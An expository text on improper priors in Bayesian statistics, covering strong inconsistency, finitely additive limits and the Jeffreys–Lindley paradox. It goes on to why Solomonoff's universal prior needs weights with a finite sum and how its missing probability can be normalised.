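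If θ is $ab$, the extra roll gives $aba$, $abb$, $aba^{-1}$ or, when $b^{-1}$ comes up and cancels the $b$, just $a$. The process is a random walk on a branching network where three of the four roads from each junction lead away from the start and one leads back. So for every θ the last roll lengthens the row with probability at least 3/4. (From an empty row, it always does.)

Now suppose that every possible row has a prior weight of 1 and that $x$ is $ab$. Four rows could have led to $x$: $a$, which the last roll lengthened, and $aba$, $abb$ and $aba^{-1}$, which it shortened. Each produces $ab$ with probability 1/4, so $m(x)=1$ and each has a posterior probability of 1/4. The probability that the last roll lengthened the row is therefore only 1/4. This probability is the same for every $x$ except the empty row, for which it is zero.

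A bettor who trusts these posteriors will sell, for 30 cents, a ticket that pays a dollar if the last roll lengthened the row. The bettor expects to gain at least 5 cents whatever $x$ is, but loses at least 45 cents on average for every θ.

Stone called this strong inconsistency. It is a case of non-conglomerability, which Druilhet defines as follows. For some event $A$ and some number $k$ between 0 and 1,

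$$P(A\mid x)<k\ \text{ for every } x,\qquad P(A\mid\theta)>k\ \text{ for every } \theta.$$

In the die example, any $k$ between 1/4 and 3/4 works. Under a proper prior, averaging $P(A\mid x)$ over the data and averaging $P(A\mid\theta)$ over the parameter both give the overall probability of $A$, so $P(A\mid x)$ cannot always be on one side of $k$ while $P(A\mid\theta)$ is always on the other. The flat prior has an infinite total, so there is no overall probability of $A$ that both averages must equal.

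Both figures are right on McCullagh and Han's reading of an improper prior. In this example, the prior describes an infinite crowd of walkers, on average one at each junction of the network, who all take one step at random. On average, three quarters of the walkers who leave a given junction move outwards, but only a quarter of those who arrive at one have done so, because three of its four neighbours lie further out. The two figures still conflict for a statistician with a single parameter, and McCullagh and Han cite a standard multivariate analysis in which their construction reproduces a strongly inconsistent posterior. They argue that a theory about infinitely many parameters should not be judged by a test designed for one.

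Druilhet blames the prior's flatness here, not its infinite total. Each added letter triples the number of possible rows, so equal weight on every row gives length $k+1$ nine times the weight of length $k-1$. That factor of nine turns odds of 3 to 1 in favour of lengthening into odds of 3 to 1 against. Druilhet instead spreads the weight evenly over lengths, and then evenly over the rows of each length. This prior is also improper, but for every $x$ of two or more letters it gives a probability of 3/4 that the last roll lengthened the row, matching the figure for known θ.

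Druilhet adds that a proper prior can mislead in practice in the same way. Suppose a statistician expects rows of at most a few hundred thousand letters but, to be safe, spreads the prior evenly over all rows of up to several million letters. For every $x$ the statistician expects to see, the posterior probability of lengthening is still 1/4. This is a fair point, but such a prior also puts about two thirds of its weight on rows of exactly the maximum length, which contradicts the statistician's own expectations.

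### Limits and where the data fall

Cutting off the flat prior at length M accounts for the missing probability. For rows $x$ shorter than M, the probability that the last roll lengthened the row is 1/4, or zero if $x$ is empty. For rows of length M or M + 1 it is 1, because the prior excludes any longer θ that could have been shortened to $x$. About two thirds of the data are rows of these two lengths, so the overall probability that a roll lengthens the row is 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 1/4 = 3/4, as required. With a larger M, about two thirds of the data still have length M or M + 1.

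*The Marginalization Paradox and the Formal Bayes' Law* (Wallstrom, 2007) traces the long dispute between Jaynes and the statisticians Dawid, Stone and Zidek to how the limit is taken. All three accepted Jaynes's view of improper priors as limits, but Jaynes took the limit separately for each fixed $x$. Stone required the error to vanish on average over the data that each proper prior predicts, which Wallstrom calls a probability limit.

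The two limits can differ even for a single normal measurement. Let θ have prior weight $e^{\theta}$, and let the reading $x$ be normal with mean θ and standard deviation 1. The formal posterior, obtained by putting the improper prior straight into Bayes' rule, is centred on $x+1$. This is another strong inconsistency, because for every θ the reading falls below θ half the time, but after every reading the posterior probability that it did so is 0.84.

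One proper approximation to this prior is a normal distribution with mean 100 and variance 100. If the reading is 0, the posterior is centred on 0.99, close to the formal answer of 1. But under this prior, readings are likely to be around 100, and at a reading of 100 the posterior is centred on 100 while the formal posterior is centred on 101. If the mean and variance increase together, the posterior approaches the formal posterior at any fixed reading. But where readings are likely to fall, it approaches a normal distribution centred on the reading $x$, and this distribution is the probability limit.

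*Inconsistency between Frequentist and Bayesian inference* (Druilhet and Saint Loubert Bié, 2026) proves that a strongly inconsistent posterior cannot be a limit of this averaged kind for any sequence of proper priors. In the die example, the posterior probability that the last roll lengthened the row averages at least 3/4 over the data under any proper prior, but it never exceeds 1/4 under the flat prior. The flat prior's posterior therefore differs from every proper prior's by at least 1/2 on average.

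Wallstrom shows that the marginalisation paradox also disappears if one accepts only probability limits, but this is very restrictive because such limits seem to be rare. For priors derived from a problem's symmetries, Stone showed that probability limits require a condition called amenability, which means roughly that large regions can have comparatively small edges. Intervals on a line meet this condition because the two ends of a very long interval hold a negligible share of it, but rows of die rolls do not. Wallstrom concludes that the flat prior on a normal mean is safe, while many of the improper priors used in multivariate statistics are probably not.

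In the light bulb example, the two calculations agree on 0.61 if φ has prior weight 1/φ instead of a flat prior. Stone and Dawid attributed this agreement to 1/φ being the usual prior for a scale. *On the proper treatment of improper distributions* calls it more of a coincidence, because the ratio is still not sigma-finite. The cut-off test supports Stone and Dawid's explanation. The weight 1/φ gives every tenfold range of φ the same weight, so if the prior spans a hundred such ranges, only a few lie near an edge, and for most data the posterior given both lifetimes is very close to 0.61.

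Some statisticians call an improper prior permissible if the average error, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two posteriors, vanishes along some sequence of cut-offs. The 2026 paper by Druilhet and Saint Loubert Bié gives examples where the error vanishes along one sequence but not another. In other examples, the error vanishes but a weaker inconsistency remains, which is also impossible under a proper prior.

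### Even numbers and finite additivity

The cut-off matters most when the improper prior gives no answer, as with the probability that a whole number is even. Keeping the numbers from 0 to $n$ gives 1/2 in the limit, as counting in the usual order did. *Improper vs finitely additive distributions as limits of countably additive probabilities* (Druilhet and Saint Loubert Bié, 2019) compares this with keeping the even numbers up to $2n^2$ and the odd numbers up to $2n+1$, which gives 1 in the limit. At $n=100$, this second cut-off keeps 10,001 even numbers and 101 odd ones, so the probability is already 0.99. Both cut-offs still converge to the same flat prior, because both give equal weight to every number they keep and eventually keep them all.

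Bruno de Finetti preferred to take the limit as a finitely additive probability, which has a total of one but needs to add up only over finitely many separate sets. It can therefore give each whole number probability zero and the set of all whole numbers probability one. The set of even numbers then has a definite probability, but the two cut-offs lead to different finitely additive probabilities, one giving 1/2 and the other 1.

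We could require that adding 1 to every number in a set leaves the set's probability unchanged. The even numbers must then have probability 1/2, because adding 1 turns them into the odd numbers. But many other sets still have no fixed probability. Druilhet and Saint Loubert Bié show that for any two values between 0 and 1, some set has the first as its long-run frequency and the second as its probability under some finitely additive distribution that meets this requirement.

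Their paper shows that the improper prior and the finitely additive probability don't determine each other, so they can't be treated as two descriptions of one idealised uniform distribution. Take the uniform distribution on the numbers from 0 to a million. The numbers up to 1,000 hold about 0.1% of the probability. If we redistribute that 0.1% among them in any proportions, no set's probability changes by more than 0.001. Now let the upper limit $n$ grow, and each time redistribute the probability of the numbers up to $\sqrt n$. The largest change in any set's probability shrinks to zero, so the finitely additive limits stay the same. But every whole number eventually falls within the redistributed block, so the improper limit is whatever weighting we chose.

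Haldane's prior for a coin illustrates the difference. It is the improper limit of beta distributions, a standard family of proper priors for a coin's bias, as their two parameters $a$ and $b$ shrink to zero. The limit is the same no matter how they shrink, but the probability of a head on the first toss is $a/(a+b)$, which depends on their ratio. If $a$ is always twice $b$, the finitely additive limit puts two thirds of the probability arbitrarily close to certain heads and one third arbitrarily close to certain tails. Haldane's prior gives the relative weights of the biases in between but does not determine how the probability divides between the ends.

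Non-conglomerability also arises under finite additivity. Suppose two people independently pick whole numbers, each from a distribution that gives each number probability zero. Whatever number the first person picks, only finitely many numbers are less than or equal to it, so the second person's number is larger with probability 1. By the same reasoning, given the second person's number, the first person's is larger with probability 1.

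### Comparing two models

Multiplying an improper prior by a constant doesn't change its predictions, because each prediction is a ratio of two totals and the constant cancels. When we compare two models that each have their own prior, a constant can multiply one model's total but not the other's, so it doesn't cancel and the comparison changes.

Suppose that a reading $x$ has standard deviation 1. One model fixes its mean at zero. The other leaves the mean θ unknown, with a flat prior of weight $c$ per unit of length. The marginal likelihoods are $e^{-x^2/2}/\sqrt{2\pi}$ for the fixed mean and $c$ for the unknown one. If we give the two models equal odds beforehand, then

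$$P(\text{mean is zero}\mid x)=\frac{1}{1+c\sqrt{2\pi}\,e^{x^2/2}}.$$

For a reading of 2, this is 0.84 if $c=0.01$, 0.05 if $c=1$ and 0.0005 if $c=100$. If the measurements are in metres, an analyst who writes the flat prior as "1 per metre" gets 0.05, and one who writes it as "1 per centimetre" gets 0.0005. Both analysts would get the same posterior for θ within the second model.

A very wide proper prior doesn't solve the problem. The table uses a normal prior centred on zero for the unknown mean, again with equal odds for the two models and a reading of 2.

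| Standard deviation of the prior | Best estimate of θ if unknown | Probability that the mean is zero |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.34 |
| 10 | 1.98 | 0.58 |
| 1,000 | 2.00 | 0.993 |

Widening the prior from 10 to 1,000 hardly affects the estimate but raises the probability that the mean is zero from about even to nearly certain. A wider prior spreads its predictions over readings far from 2, so the observed reading supports it less. As the width grows, the probability that the mean is zero tends to 1 for any fixed reading, even one that a conventional significance test would count as strong evidence against zero. Statisticians call this the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox. *On the proper treatment of improper distributions* reports Bioche and Druilhet's explanation that, even after rescaling, the half-and-half priors converge to a point at zero alone, rather than to that point plus a flat line.

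Taraldsen and colleagues answer that a point plus a flat line is still a legitimate prior if one treats it as a single measure. Multiplying the whole measure by a constant changes nothing, but changing the weight of the point relative to the line does affect the result. They hold that the analyst must supply this relative weight, since no prior represents ignorance. With $c=1$, the value zero has the same weight as a stretch of the line of length 1. They note that the result is then close to the ordinary p-value. For a reading of 2, the formula gives 0.051 and the p-value is 0.046.

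That resemblance is weak support, because reasonable proper priors give quite different figures. Taraldsen and colleagues themselves cite a bound from James Berger's textbook. It covers every proper prior that puts half its probability on a mean of zero and spreads the rest symmetrically around zero, never giving more weight to values farther away. For a reading of 1.96, where the p-value is 0.05, the posterior probability that the mean is zero is at least 0.29 under all of these priors.

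The constant does cancel if both models contain the same unknown with the same improper prior. Otherwise, we can use the first measurement to turn the flat prior into a proper posterior and compare the models only on later measurements. This removes $c$, but the result depends on which measurement comes first. Suppose the readings are 3 and 1. If we use the 3 to make the prior proper and compare the models on the 1, starting from equal odds, the zero-mean model has probability 0.70. If we use the 1 first and compare them on the 3, it has probability 0.04, because the comparison now includes the reading of 3, which is the main evidence against a zero mean.

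## Why weights over programs must have a finite sum

Solomonoff's first weighting of programs was an improper prior. In a report of November 1960, he proposed that a sequence of symbols should have a high prior probability if it has a short description, meaning a short program that makes a general-purpose computer print it. He gave each program of n binary digits the weight $2^{-n}$. But there are $2^n$ strings of n digits, so the weights for each length add up to 1, and the sum over all lengths is infinite. Gács and Vitányi (2011), in *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*, list this problem among the technical ones the 1960 report had to deal with.

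### Programs with end markers

The weights $2^{-n}$ are equal for all strings of the same length $n$, and their total is the same for every length. They are therefore the flat prior from the urn example, with program length in place of the number of tickets.

In the urn, two draws of ticket 1 were enough for definite predictions because that result is very unlikely when N is large. Data do not count against long programs in the same way. According to Gács and Vitányi, Solomonoff's early machines used markers to show where the input ended, so any string of digits could be an input. Suppose a universal machine of this kind prints the string $x$ after reading a certain 30-digit code and ignores the rest of its input. For every n from 30 upwards, a fraction $2^{-30}$ of the n-digit strings begin with that code. Each of these lengths therefore adds at least $2^{-30}$, about a billionth, to $m(x)$,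 so the sum over all lengths is infinite.

A more complicated $x$ needs a longer code, which makes the fraction smaller but never zero. The strings $x0$ and $x1$ have infinite totals for the same reason. The ratio formula therefore gives infinity over infinity whatever the data, and this follows from the weights and the end markers alone.

The sum of the weights only narrowly fails to be finite. If we list all strings in order of length, the weight of the $i$-th string lies between $1/i$ and $2/i$, so the sum diverges about as slowly as 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …. Dividing the weight of every non-empty n-digit string by n² would give those strings a total weight of π²/6, but dividing by n would leave the total infinite.

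The 1960 report dealt with the problem by multiplying the weight of each string of length k by $(1-\varepsilon)^k$, where ε is a small positive number. The total is then

$$1+(1-\varepsilon)+(1-\varepsilon)^2+\dots=\frac{1}{\varepsilon},$$

which is finite, so we can rescale it to one. The result is the same as drawing a length k with probability $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^k$ and then flipping a coin for each digit. If ε is 0.01, the average length is 99 digits, and a program has 1,000 digits or more with probability of only about 1 in 23,000. If ε is 0.001, that probability is more than a third. So the choice of ε is an assumption about how complicated the source of the data is likely to be, and nothing in the problem determines it. Gács and Vitányi call the device ad hoc.

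We could try to avoid the choice by letting ε shrink to zero and taking the limit of the ratios. Suppose a machine prints 0s forever if its input begins with 1. If its input begins with 0, it prints 1s forever when the input has an even length and nothing when the length is odd. Every length then contributes weight 1/2 to an output of 0s, but only the even lengths contribute 1/2 to an output of 1s. Given that the machine prints something, the probability that it prints 0s tends to 2/3 as ε shrinks. If we instead add up two even lengths for every odd one, it tends to 3/5. As with the even numbers, the answer depends on the order we use. Taking programs in order of length is therefore an assumption in addition to the weights, though it seems natural to anyone who prefers short programs.

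Four years later, Solomonoff's *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (1964) presented four models of induction, with informal arguments that at least three of them were equivalent. One model amounts to Bayesian inference with a prior based on the lengths of inputs to a universal Turing machine. Gács and Vitányi report that the paper still offers the earlier weighted sum over all descriptions. It also takes a different limit to get conditional probabilities. If only the shortest program for each string counts, every weight and every ratio of weights is a power of two, which rules out a prediction of 2/3. The 1964 paper therefore added up the probabilities of all continuations of a given length and let that length grow.

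The same paper also defines an early form of the solution, a prior based on a precursor of the monotone machine. Solomonoff kept this part when he described the proposal in 1978 in *Abstracts of Selected Publications*, where the machine is universal and has a one-way output tape and random digits on a one-way input tape. Leonid Levin, a student of Andrei Kolmogorov, gave the idea its present form in 1970.

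### Programs that mark their own end

If we remove the end markers, the machine reads its input one digit at a time, and only when it needs another, so the program itself has to determine where it ends. Such a program is called self-delimiting. No self-delimiting program can be the beginning of another, because the machine would stop after reading the shorter one and never reach the rest. A set of strings in which none is the beginning of another is called prefix-free.

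One way to make any string self-delimiting is to write each digit twice and finish with 01, so that 101 becomes 11001101. A string of n digits then becomes 2n + 2 digits long. The $2^n$ strings of original length n have a combined weight of $2^n\times2^{-(2n+2)}=2^{-(n+2)}$, which shrinks as n grows, and the total over all lengths is 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + … = 1/2.

They have to shrink in every prefix-free set, however cleverly someone designs the code. This follows from the Kraft inequality:

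$$\sum_{p}2^{-\ell(p)}\le 1,$$

where the sum runs over all the strings p in the set and $\ell(p)$ is the length of p. The proof is easiest to see with three code words.

| Code word | Weight | Three-digit strings that begin with it | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 000, 001, 010, 011 | 0 to 1/2 |
| 10 | 1/4 | 100, 101 | 1/2 to 3/4 |
| 110 | 1/8 | 110 | 3/4 to 7/8 |

No three-digit string appears in two rows, because if it began with two different code words, one of them would be the beginning of the other. The rows therefore contain 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 of the eight possible strings, so the weights add up to 7/8. If we added the code word 00, which begins with the code word 0, we would count 000 and 001 twice and the sum would rise to 9/8.

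For any finite prefix-free set, let L be the length of its longest string. Each string p is the beginning of $2^{L-\ell(p)}$ strings of length L. These groups do not overlap, and only $2^L$ strings of that length exist, so

$$\sum_p 2^{L-\ell(p)}\le 2^L.$$

Dividing by $2^L$ gives the inequality. An infinite prefix-free set satisfies it too, since the sum over every finite subset is at most one.

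Télécom Paris' *See why the series in the definition of algorithmic probability always converges* gives another proof, shown in the last column of the table. Putting "0." in front of a code word gives a binary fraction, which marks the start of an interval whose length is the code word's weight. The intervals do not overlap and all lie between 0 and 1, so the weights sum to at most 1. Scholarpedia's *Algorithmic probability* remarks that this bound should be obvious because the sum is a probability. A run of coin flips can begin with at most one of the code words, so the sum is the chance that it begins with any of them.

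On a monotone machine, one program can extend another. In the small machine described earlier, the input 0 is enough to print a 0, and the longer input 000 prints 0s for ever, so the complete set of programs is not prefix-free. But $M(x)$ counts only the minimal programs for $x$, and these are prefix-free, because a program that extended another program for $x$ would not be minimal. The Kraft inequality then gives $M(x)\le 1$ for each $x$ separately. Infinitely many programs still contribute, and the ratio $M(xy)/M(x)$ is no longer restricted to powers of two.

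Long programs also no longer dominate the total, whereas with end markers they made an infinite contribution to every string. Gács and Vitányi give bounds that compare $M(x)$ with the weight of the shortest program whose output begins with $x$. If that program has 1,000 digits, it contributes $2^{-1000}$, and all the others together can raise the total to at most about $2^{-980}$, apart from a constant factor.

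### Which weightings correspond to a machine

Grouping programs by the machine they simulate turned $M$ into a weighted sum over machines, with weights $2^{-\ell(c_i)}$. The codes $c_i$ are prefix-free, so by the Kraft inequality these weights also sum to at most one. Wood and colleagues prove the converse too, that every suitable weighting that sums to at most one comes from some universal machine.

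Their result concerns semimeasures that are lower semicomputable, which means that a program can produce better and better lower bounds on each value, though it may never be able to tell how close it has come. Every monotone machine fed with coin flips produces a semimeasure of this kind, and every semimeasure of this kind comes from some monotone machine. (The empty string is an exception throughout, because every machine's output begins with it and it therefore always has weight 1.) A universal mixture is a weighted sum of all of them,

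$$\xi(x)=\sum_i w_i\,\nu_i(x),\qquad w_i>0,\qquad \sum_i w_i\le 1,$$

where the weights must also be lower semicomputable. Levin's definition of the universal prior was a mixture of this sort. Mathematicians already knew that $M$ and $\xi$ are each at least a constant multiple of the other. Wood and colleagues show that the two definitions give exactly the same class of priors.

To build a machine from weights, we have to turn each weight into code words. Suppose there are only two machines, A with weight 5/8 and B with weight 3/8. Since 5/8 = 1/2 + 1/8 and 3/8 = 1/4 + 1/8, we can give A the code words 0 and 100, and B the code words 11 and 101. A machine that reads one of these code words and then imitates the corresponding machine will imitate A with probability 5/8 when its input comes from fair coin flips. For a universal mixture, the construction does this with infinitely many machines.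 It may be possible to compute only rising lower bounds on a weight, so each time a bound rises, the construction adds code words to cover the increase.

By a standard theorem, we can always find the next code word as long as the weights of all the code words add up to at most one. We can rescale weights with a larger finite total to meet this condition, but not weights with an infinite total, so no machine fed with coin flips corresponds to an infinite total.

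A third definition requires only dominance. A lower semicomputable semimeasure is universally dominant if it is at least some positive constant times every other one. Every Solomonoff prior is dominant, with the machine's weight as the constant, but Wood and colleagues prove that some dominant semimeasures are not Solomonoff priors. They change a dominant semimeasure so that the first digit is 0 or 1 with weight exactly 1/2 each. The result is still dominant, but it has no probability missing at the first digit, whereas a Solomonoff prior has some missing at every digit.

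### Waiting for data

A forecaster could still do without the universal machine by putting weights with an infinite sum directly on the hypotheses and waiting until the data make $m(x)$ finite. The flat prior on a normal mean works this way.

Equal weights do not give well-defined predictions. Suppose every computable sequence, meaning every endless sequence that some program prints, has weight 1, and the data so far are 0110. For every n, the sequence that continues with n more 1s and then 0s forever is computable. Each of these sequences gives the data probability 1, so $m(0110)$ is infinite, and the same is true of any other finite string. After any data, infinitely many of the hypotheses that fit continue with a 0 and infinitely many with a 1. Decreasing weights have the same problem if they all stay above some positive number.

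With unequal weights, $m(x)$ can be finite for some strings. But if every hypothesis predicts forever, with probabilities for the next digit that always sum to one, the earlier argument about coin tosses still applies. Whenever $m(x)$ is infinite, $m(x0)$ or $m(x1)$ is infinite too, so some endless sequence never gets a definite prediction. Therefore, no fixed number of digits is enough to guarantee a definite prediction.

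Haldane's prior on a coin's bias never gives a prediction if the sequence is all heads or all tails. Failing on these two sequences would be a serious failure for universal induction, since very short programs print them.

In *Universal Prediction*, Sterkenburg (2018) defines a prediction method as a function that assigns a prediction to every finite sequence. By that definition, a weighting of hypotheses that predict forever can be a prediction method only if the weights have a finite sum.

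The condition that the hypotheses predict for ever is needed here. Suppose we give weight 1 to each of infinitely many programs that never print anything, and a finite total weight to all the others. The prior's total is infinite, but the first digit eliminates every silent program and leaves $m(0)$ and $m(1)$ finite. The infinite weight is all semimeasure loss. The forecaster cannot say how probable it is that a digit will appear, but once one has appeared, the silent programs make no difference.

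### Avoiding only an uncomputable sequence

The coin-toss argument shows only that at least one sequence has no predictions, and that sequence need not be computable. Predictions could therefore still be defined for every computable sequence, which matters because universal induction assumes a computable source.

Let α be an uncomputable sequence. For each n ≥ 0, consider the sequence that copies the first n digits of α, flips the next one, and continues with 0s forever. If α begins 1011, the first four of these sequences are 0000…, 1100…, 1000… and 10100…. Each is computable, because a program can store the finite part that comes from α. Suppose we start with a proper prior that gives some weight to every computable measure, and add a weight of 1 to each of these sequences.

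The extra weights have an infinite total. While the data agree with α, all but finitely many of the extra sequences fit, so $m(x)$ is infinite. After 101, for example, only the first three have dropped out. Once the data differ from α, the only extra sequence that can still fit is the one that first differs from α at the same digit as the data. If the data are 11, that sequence is 1100…, and $m(11)$ is at most 2. If the next digit is a 1, that sequence drops out too, and from then on the predictions are those of the proper prior.

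Since α is uncomputable, every computable sequence differs from it somewhere. This improper prior therefore eventually gives definite predictions on every computable sequence, and α is the only sequence on which it never does.

It also works when the source is partly random. No computable measure can give α a positive probability, because a program could then use that probability to compute α's digits. Data from a computable source therefore eventually differ from α with probability 1. If the source is a fair coin, the first difference comes at the second digit on average.

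For some choices of α, we can write down the whole list of extra sequences without knowing α. For example, suppose all programs are numbered, and the n-th digit of α is 1 if program n eventually halts and 0 if it runs forever. Alan Turing proved that no program can compute this sequence. But at stage s, a program can run the first s programs for s steps each, write a 1 for each one that has halted, and write 0s everywhere else. These approximations approach α as s grows, because each digit changes at most once. We can give weight 1 to the approximation from every stage. After any data that differ from α, only finitely many of these approximations still fit, so $m(x)$ is again finite.

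Apart from the infinite running time, this version has a practical defect. No program can decide, for every string, whether it agrees with α so far, because such a program could compute α one digit at a time, and α is uncomputable. A forecaster using these weights would have definite predictions after some finite number of digits, but would have no general way to tell when it had reached that point.

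Sterkenburg distinguishes two senses in which a prediction method could be universal. A universally reliable method does nearly as well as someone who knew the true source of the data, while a universally optimal method does nearly as well as any other prediction method on every data stream. The exceptional prior comes close to reliability for computable sources, after a delay, but it cannot be optimal because it never makes a prediction on α.

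### Errors after the delay

After the delay, the usual guarantee for universal predictors, the convergence theorem, applies again. It limits the total expected error of a Bayesian mixture whose hypotheses include the true source. The error at each digit is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the true one. In the abstract of his 1978 paper, Solomonoff states the limit as $-\tfrac12\ln C$, where C is the constant in the dominance inequality.

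For a proper prior, C is the prior weight $w$ of the true hypothesis μ. Under an improper prior, its share of the total is undefined at the start. But suppose that the data $x$ have made $m(x)$ finite and that $\mu(x)$ is positive. The total $m(xy)$ includes the term $w\,\mu(xy)$, so it is at least that large. Dividing by $m(x)$ gives

$$\frac{m(xy)}{m(x)}\ \ge\ \frac{w\,\mu(x)}{m(x)}\times\frac{\mu(xy)}{\mu(x)}.$$

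The last factor is the true probability of $y$ after $x$, and the factor before it is the posterior weight of μ. The predictions made after $x$ therefore dominate the true ones, with the posterior weight as the constant. Gács and Vitányi point out that the proof of the theorem relies only on dominance and works for any countable family of measures. The bound therefore also applies to the predictions made after $x$, with C equal to the posterior weight.

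Suppose the true sequence is computable and has weight $2^{-20}$ in the proper part of the exceptional prior. With the proper part alone, the total squared error is at most ½ × 20 × ln 2, or 6.9. With the extra sequences included, $m(x)$ is at most 2 as soon as the data depart from α. The true sequence then has posterior weight at least $2^{-21}$, and the bound on later errors is 7.3. If α is the halting sequence and a million stages still fit the data at that point, the bound is 13.8. Even a very large extra weight adds little to the bound once it is finite, because the bound grows only with its logarithm.

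The bound does not limit how long the delay can be. Some computable sequences agree with α for its first trillion digits, and on those sequences the forecaster cannot make any predictions until all trillion digits have passed.

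## The universal predictor's missing probability

Solomonoff's prior $M$ never gives infinity over infinity, because its weights have a finite sum. Its totals fall short instead. For every string $x$,

$$M(x)>M(x0)+M(x1).$$

The ratio formula still has a value, but the predictions for the next digit sum to less than one. Someone who knows another digit is coming and has to bet on it needs two probabilities that sum to one, and there are several ways to get them from $M$.

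### Programs that fall silent

The missing weight comes from runs of the machine that print $x$ and then nothing more. *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, 2011) traces it to programs that halt or enter infinite loops. Every string loses some weight this way, because a universal machine can imitate a machine that prints $x$ and then stops. The loss at $x$ is at least the weight of that machine's code. The code can be short even when $x$ is long. For example, "print a million 0s and stop" is much shorter than a million 0s.

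No algorithm can identify every program that will stop printing, so none can exclude them all before adding up the weights. Suppose an algorithm could tell, for every program, whether it will print another digit. Given any program q, we could write a new program that runs q without printing anything and then prints a 1 if q finishes. Applying the algorithm to the new program would tell us whether q ever finishes, but Turing proved that no algorithm can decide that for every q.

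It can also be hard to tell whether a single program ever stops. Goldbach's conjecture, which nobody has proved or refuted, holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A program can go through these even numbers in order, print a 0 each time it finds two suitable primes, and stop at the first number that has none. If the conjecture is true, the program prints 0s forever. If it is false, the program stops after some enormous number of 0s, and its weight goes missing.

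We might instead try to mix only machines that are certain to keep printing. We would need a list of them, but no program can produce one, as Sterkenburg explains in *Universal Prediction*. Suppose a program could list all the computable measures, $\mu_1, \mu_2, \ldots$. We could then compute a sequence whose $i$-th digit is whichever of 0 and 1 has the lower probability under $\mu_i$ given the earlier digits. The measure that gives this sequence probability 1 is computable, but it differs from every $\mu_i$ at the $i$-th digit, so it is not on the list.

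If the list may also contain machines that fall silent, the argument fails, because the calculation of the $i$-th digit may never finish. A program can list all the monotone machines, including silent ones, which makes a universal machine possible. Zvonkin and Levin gave this in 1970 as one reason for working with the wider class, and Sterkenburg takes it to be the main one. In the 2026 chapter *Solomonoff Induction*, Sterkenburg calls the semimeasure "primarily a formal necessity". On this account, the gap in $M$ results from working with a class that has a universal member, one that dominates all the others, and isn't meant to represent anything about the data.

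### Three repairs of one predictor

Four programs are enough to show what the different repairs do.

| Output | Weight |
|---|---|
| 0s for ever | 1/2 |
| a single 1, then nothing more | 1/4 |
| 1s for ever | 1/8 |
| nothing at all | 1/8 |

The string 0 has weight 1/2, and the string 1 has weight 1/4 + 1/8 = 3/8. These sum to 7/8, so a probability of 1/8 is missing at the first digit. After a 1, the ratio formula gives probability (1/8)/(3/8) = 1/3 to another 1 and probability zero to a 0, so 2/3 is missing at the second digit.

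Solomonoff normalisation rescales the two predictions at each step so that they sum to one. It starts from $M_{\text{norm}}(\epsilon)=1$, where $\epsilon$ is the empty string, and continues with

$$M_{\text{norm}}(xa)=M_{\text{norm}}(x)\,\frac{M(xa)}{M(x0)+M(x1)},$$

where $a$ is 0 or 1. In the example, the first digit is a 0 with probability (1/2)/(7/8) = 4/7 and a 1 with probability 3/7. After a 1, only another 1 is possible, so its probability rises from 1/3 to 1.

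Each step multiplies both predictions by the same factor, $M(x)/(M(x0)+M(x1))$, but this factor varies from string to string. Here it is 8/7 at the first digit and 3 after a 1. The string 11 goes from weight 1/8 to 1/8 × 8/7 × 3 = 3/7, while 00 goes only from 1/2 to 4/7. For a semimeasure the factor is never less than one, so $M_{\text{norm}}$ is at least as large as $M$ everywhere and keeps $M$'s dominance. *Sequential Predictions based on Algorithmic Complexity* applies the same rescaling to functions whose predictions sum to more than one, where the factor is less than one, with the caveat that the resulting measure may no longer be universal.

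*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes the measure mixture as another way to complete $M$ into a measure. The idea goes back to Péter Gács in 1983. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, give the formula

$$\overline M(x)=\lim_{n\to\infty}\sum_{y\text{ of length }n}M(xy).$$

The sum is the probability that the output begins with $x$ and then continues for at least $n$ more digits. A program that prints only $k$ digits stops contributing once the strings $xy$ are longer than $k$, so in the limit only infinite outputs count. For the empty $x$, the sum in our example is 1 at length zero, 7/8 at length one and 5/8 from length two onwards. For a universal machine, the sum decreases every time $n$ increases, because every string has some loss.

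The total $\overline M(\epsilon)$ is less than one, but no more probability is lost as strings get longer, so dividing every value of $\overline M$ by this constant gives a measure. In the example, the constant is 5/8. The first digit is then 0 with probability (1/2)/(5/8) = 4/5, and after a 1, the next digit is certain to be 1.

A third repair leaves all the weights as they are and adds "stop" as a possible outcome:

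$$M(x\,\text{stop})=M(x)-M(x0)-M(x1).$$

*Solomonoff Induction Violates Nicod's Criterion* (2015) builds this in by defining a semimeasure as a probability measure on finite and infinite strings together. The weight $M(x)$ is then the probability of the set of all finite and infinite strings that begin with $x$. This set consists of the strings that begin with $x0$, those that begin with $x1$, and $x$ itself, whose probability is the semimeasure loss. In the example, the empty string has probability 1/8, the string 1 has probability 1/4, and the two infinite strings have probability 5/8 between them, for a total of one.

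| Event | No repair | Solomonoff normalisation | Normalised measure mixture | Added "stop" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First digit is 0 | 1/2 | 4/7 | 4/5 | 1/2 |
| First digit is 1 | 3/8 | 3/7 | 1/5 | 3/8 |
| No first digit | no value | 0 | 0 | 1/8 |
| Another 1 after a first 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Nothing after a first 1 | no value | 0 | 0 | 2/3 |

### Why the mathematics does not choose

The weights in $M$ determine how much probability is missing after each string, but not how to divide it between 0 and 1. At the first digit, we could give the missing 1/8 entirely to 0, which would raise the probability of 0 to 5/8, or entirely to 1, which would leave the probability of 0 at 1/2. Any set of such choices, one after each string, would give us a measure. Solomonoff's rule divides the 1/8 in the ratio 4 to 3, because 0 and 1 already have weights in that ratio.

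It is reasonable to keep the ratio between the probabilities of the two possible next digits, and only Solomonoff normalisation does so at every step. But it is just as reasonable to keep the ratio between the weights of the remaining programs. The program for endless 0s has four times the weight of the program for endless 1s, and throwing out the other two programs gives no obvious reason to change that. We can't keep both ratios, because once we rule out stopping, the first digit determines the whole sequence. The odds on the first digit must then equal the odds on the two endless sequences, but the first ratio is 4 to 3 and the second is 4 to 1.

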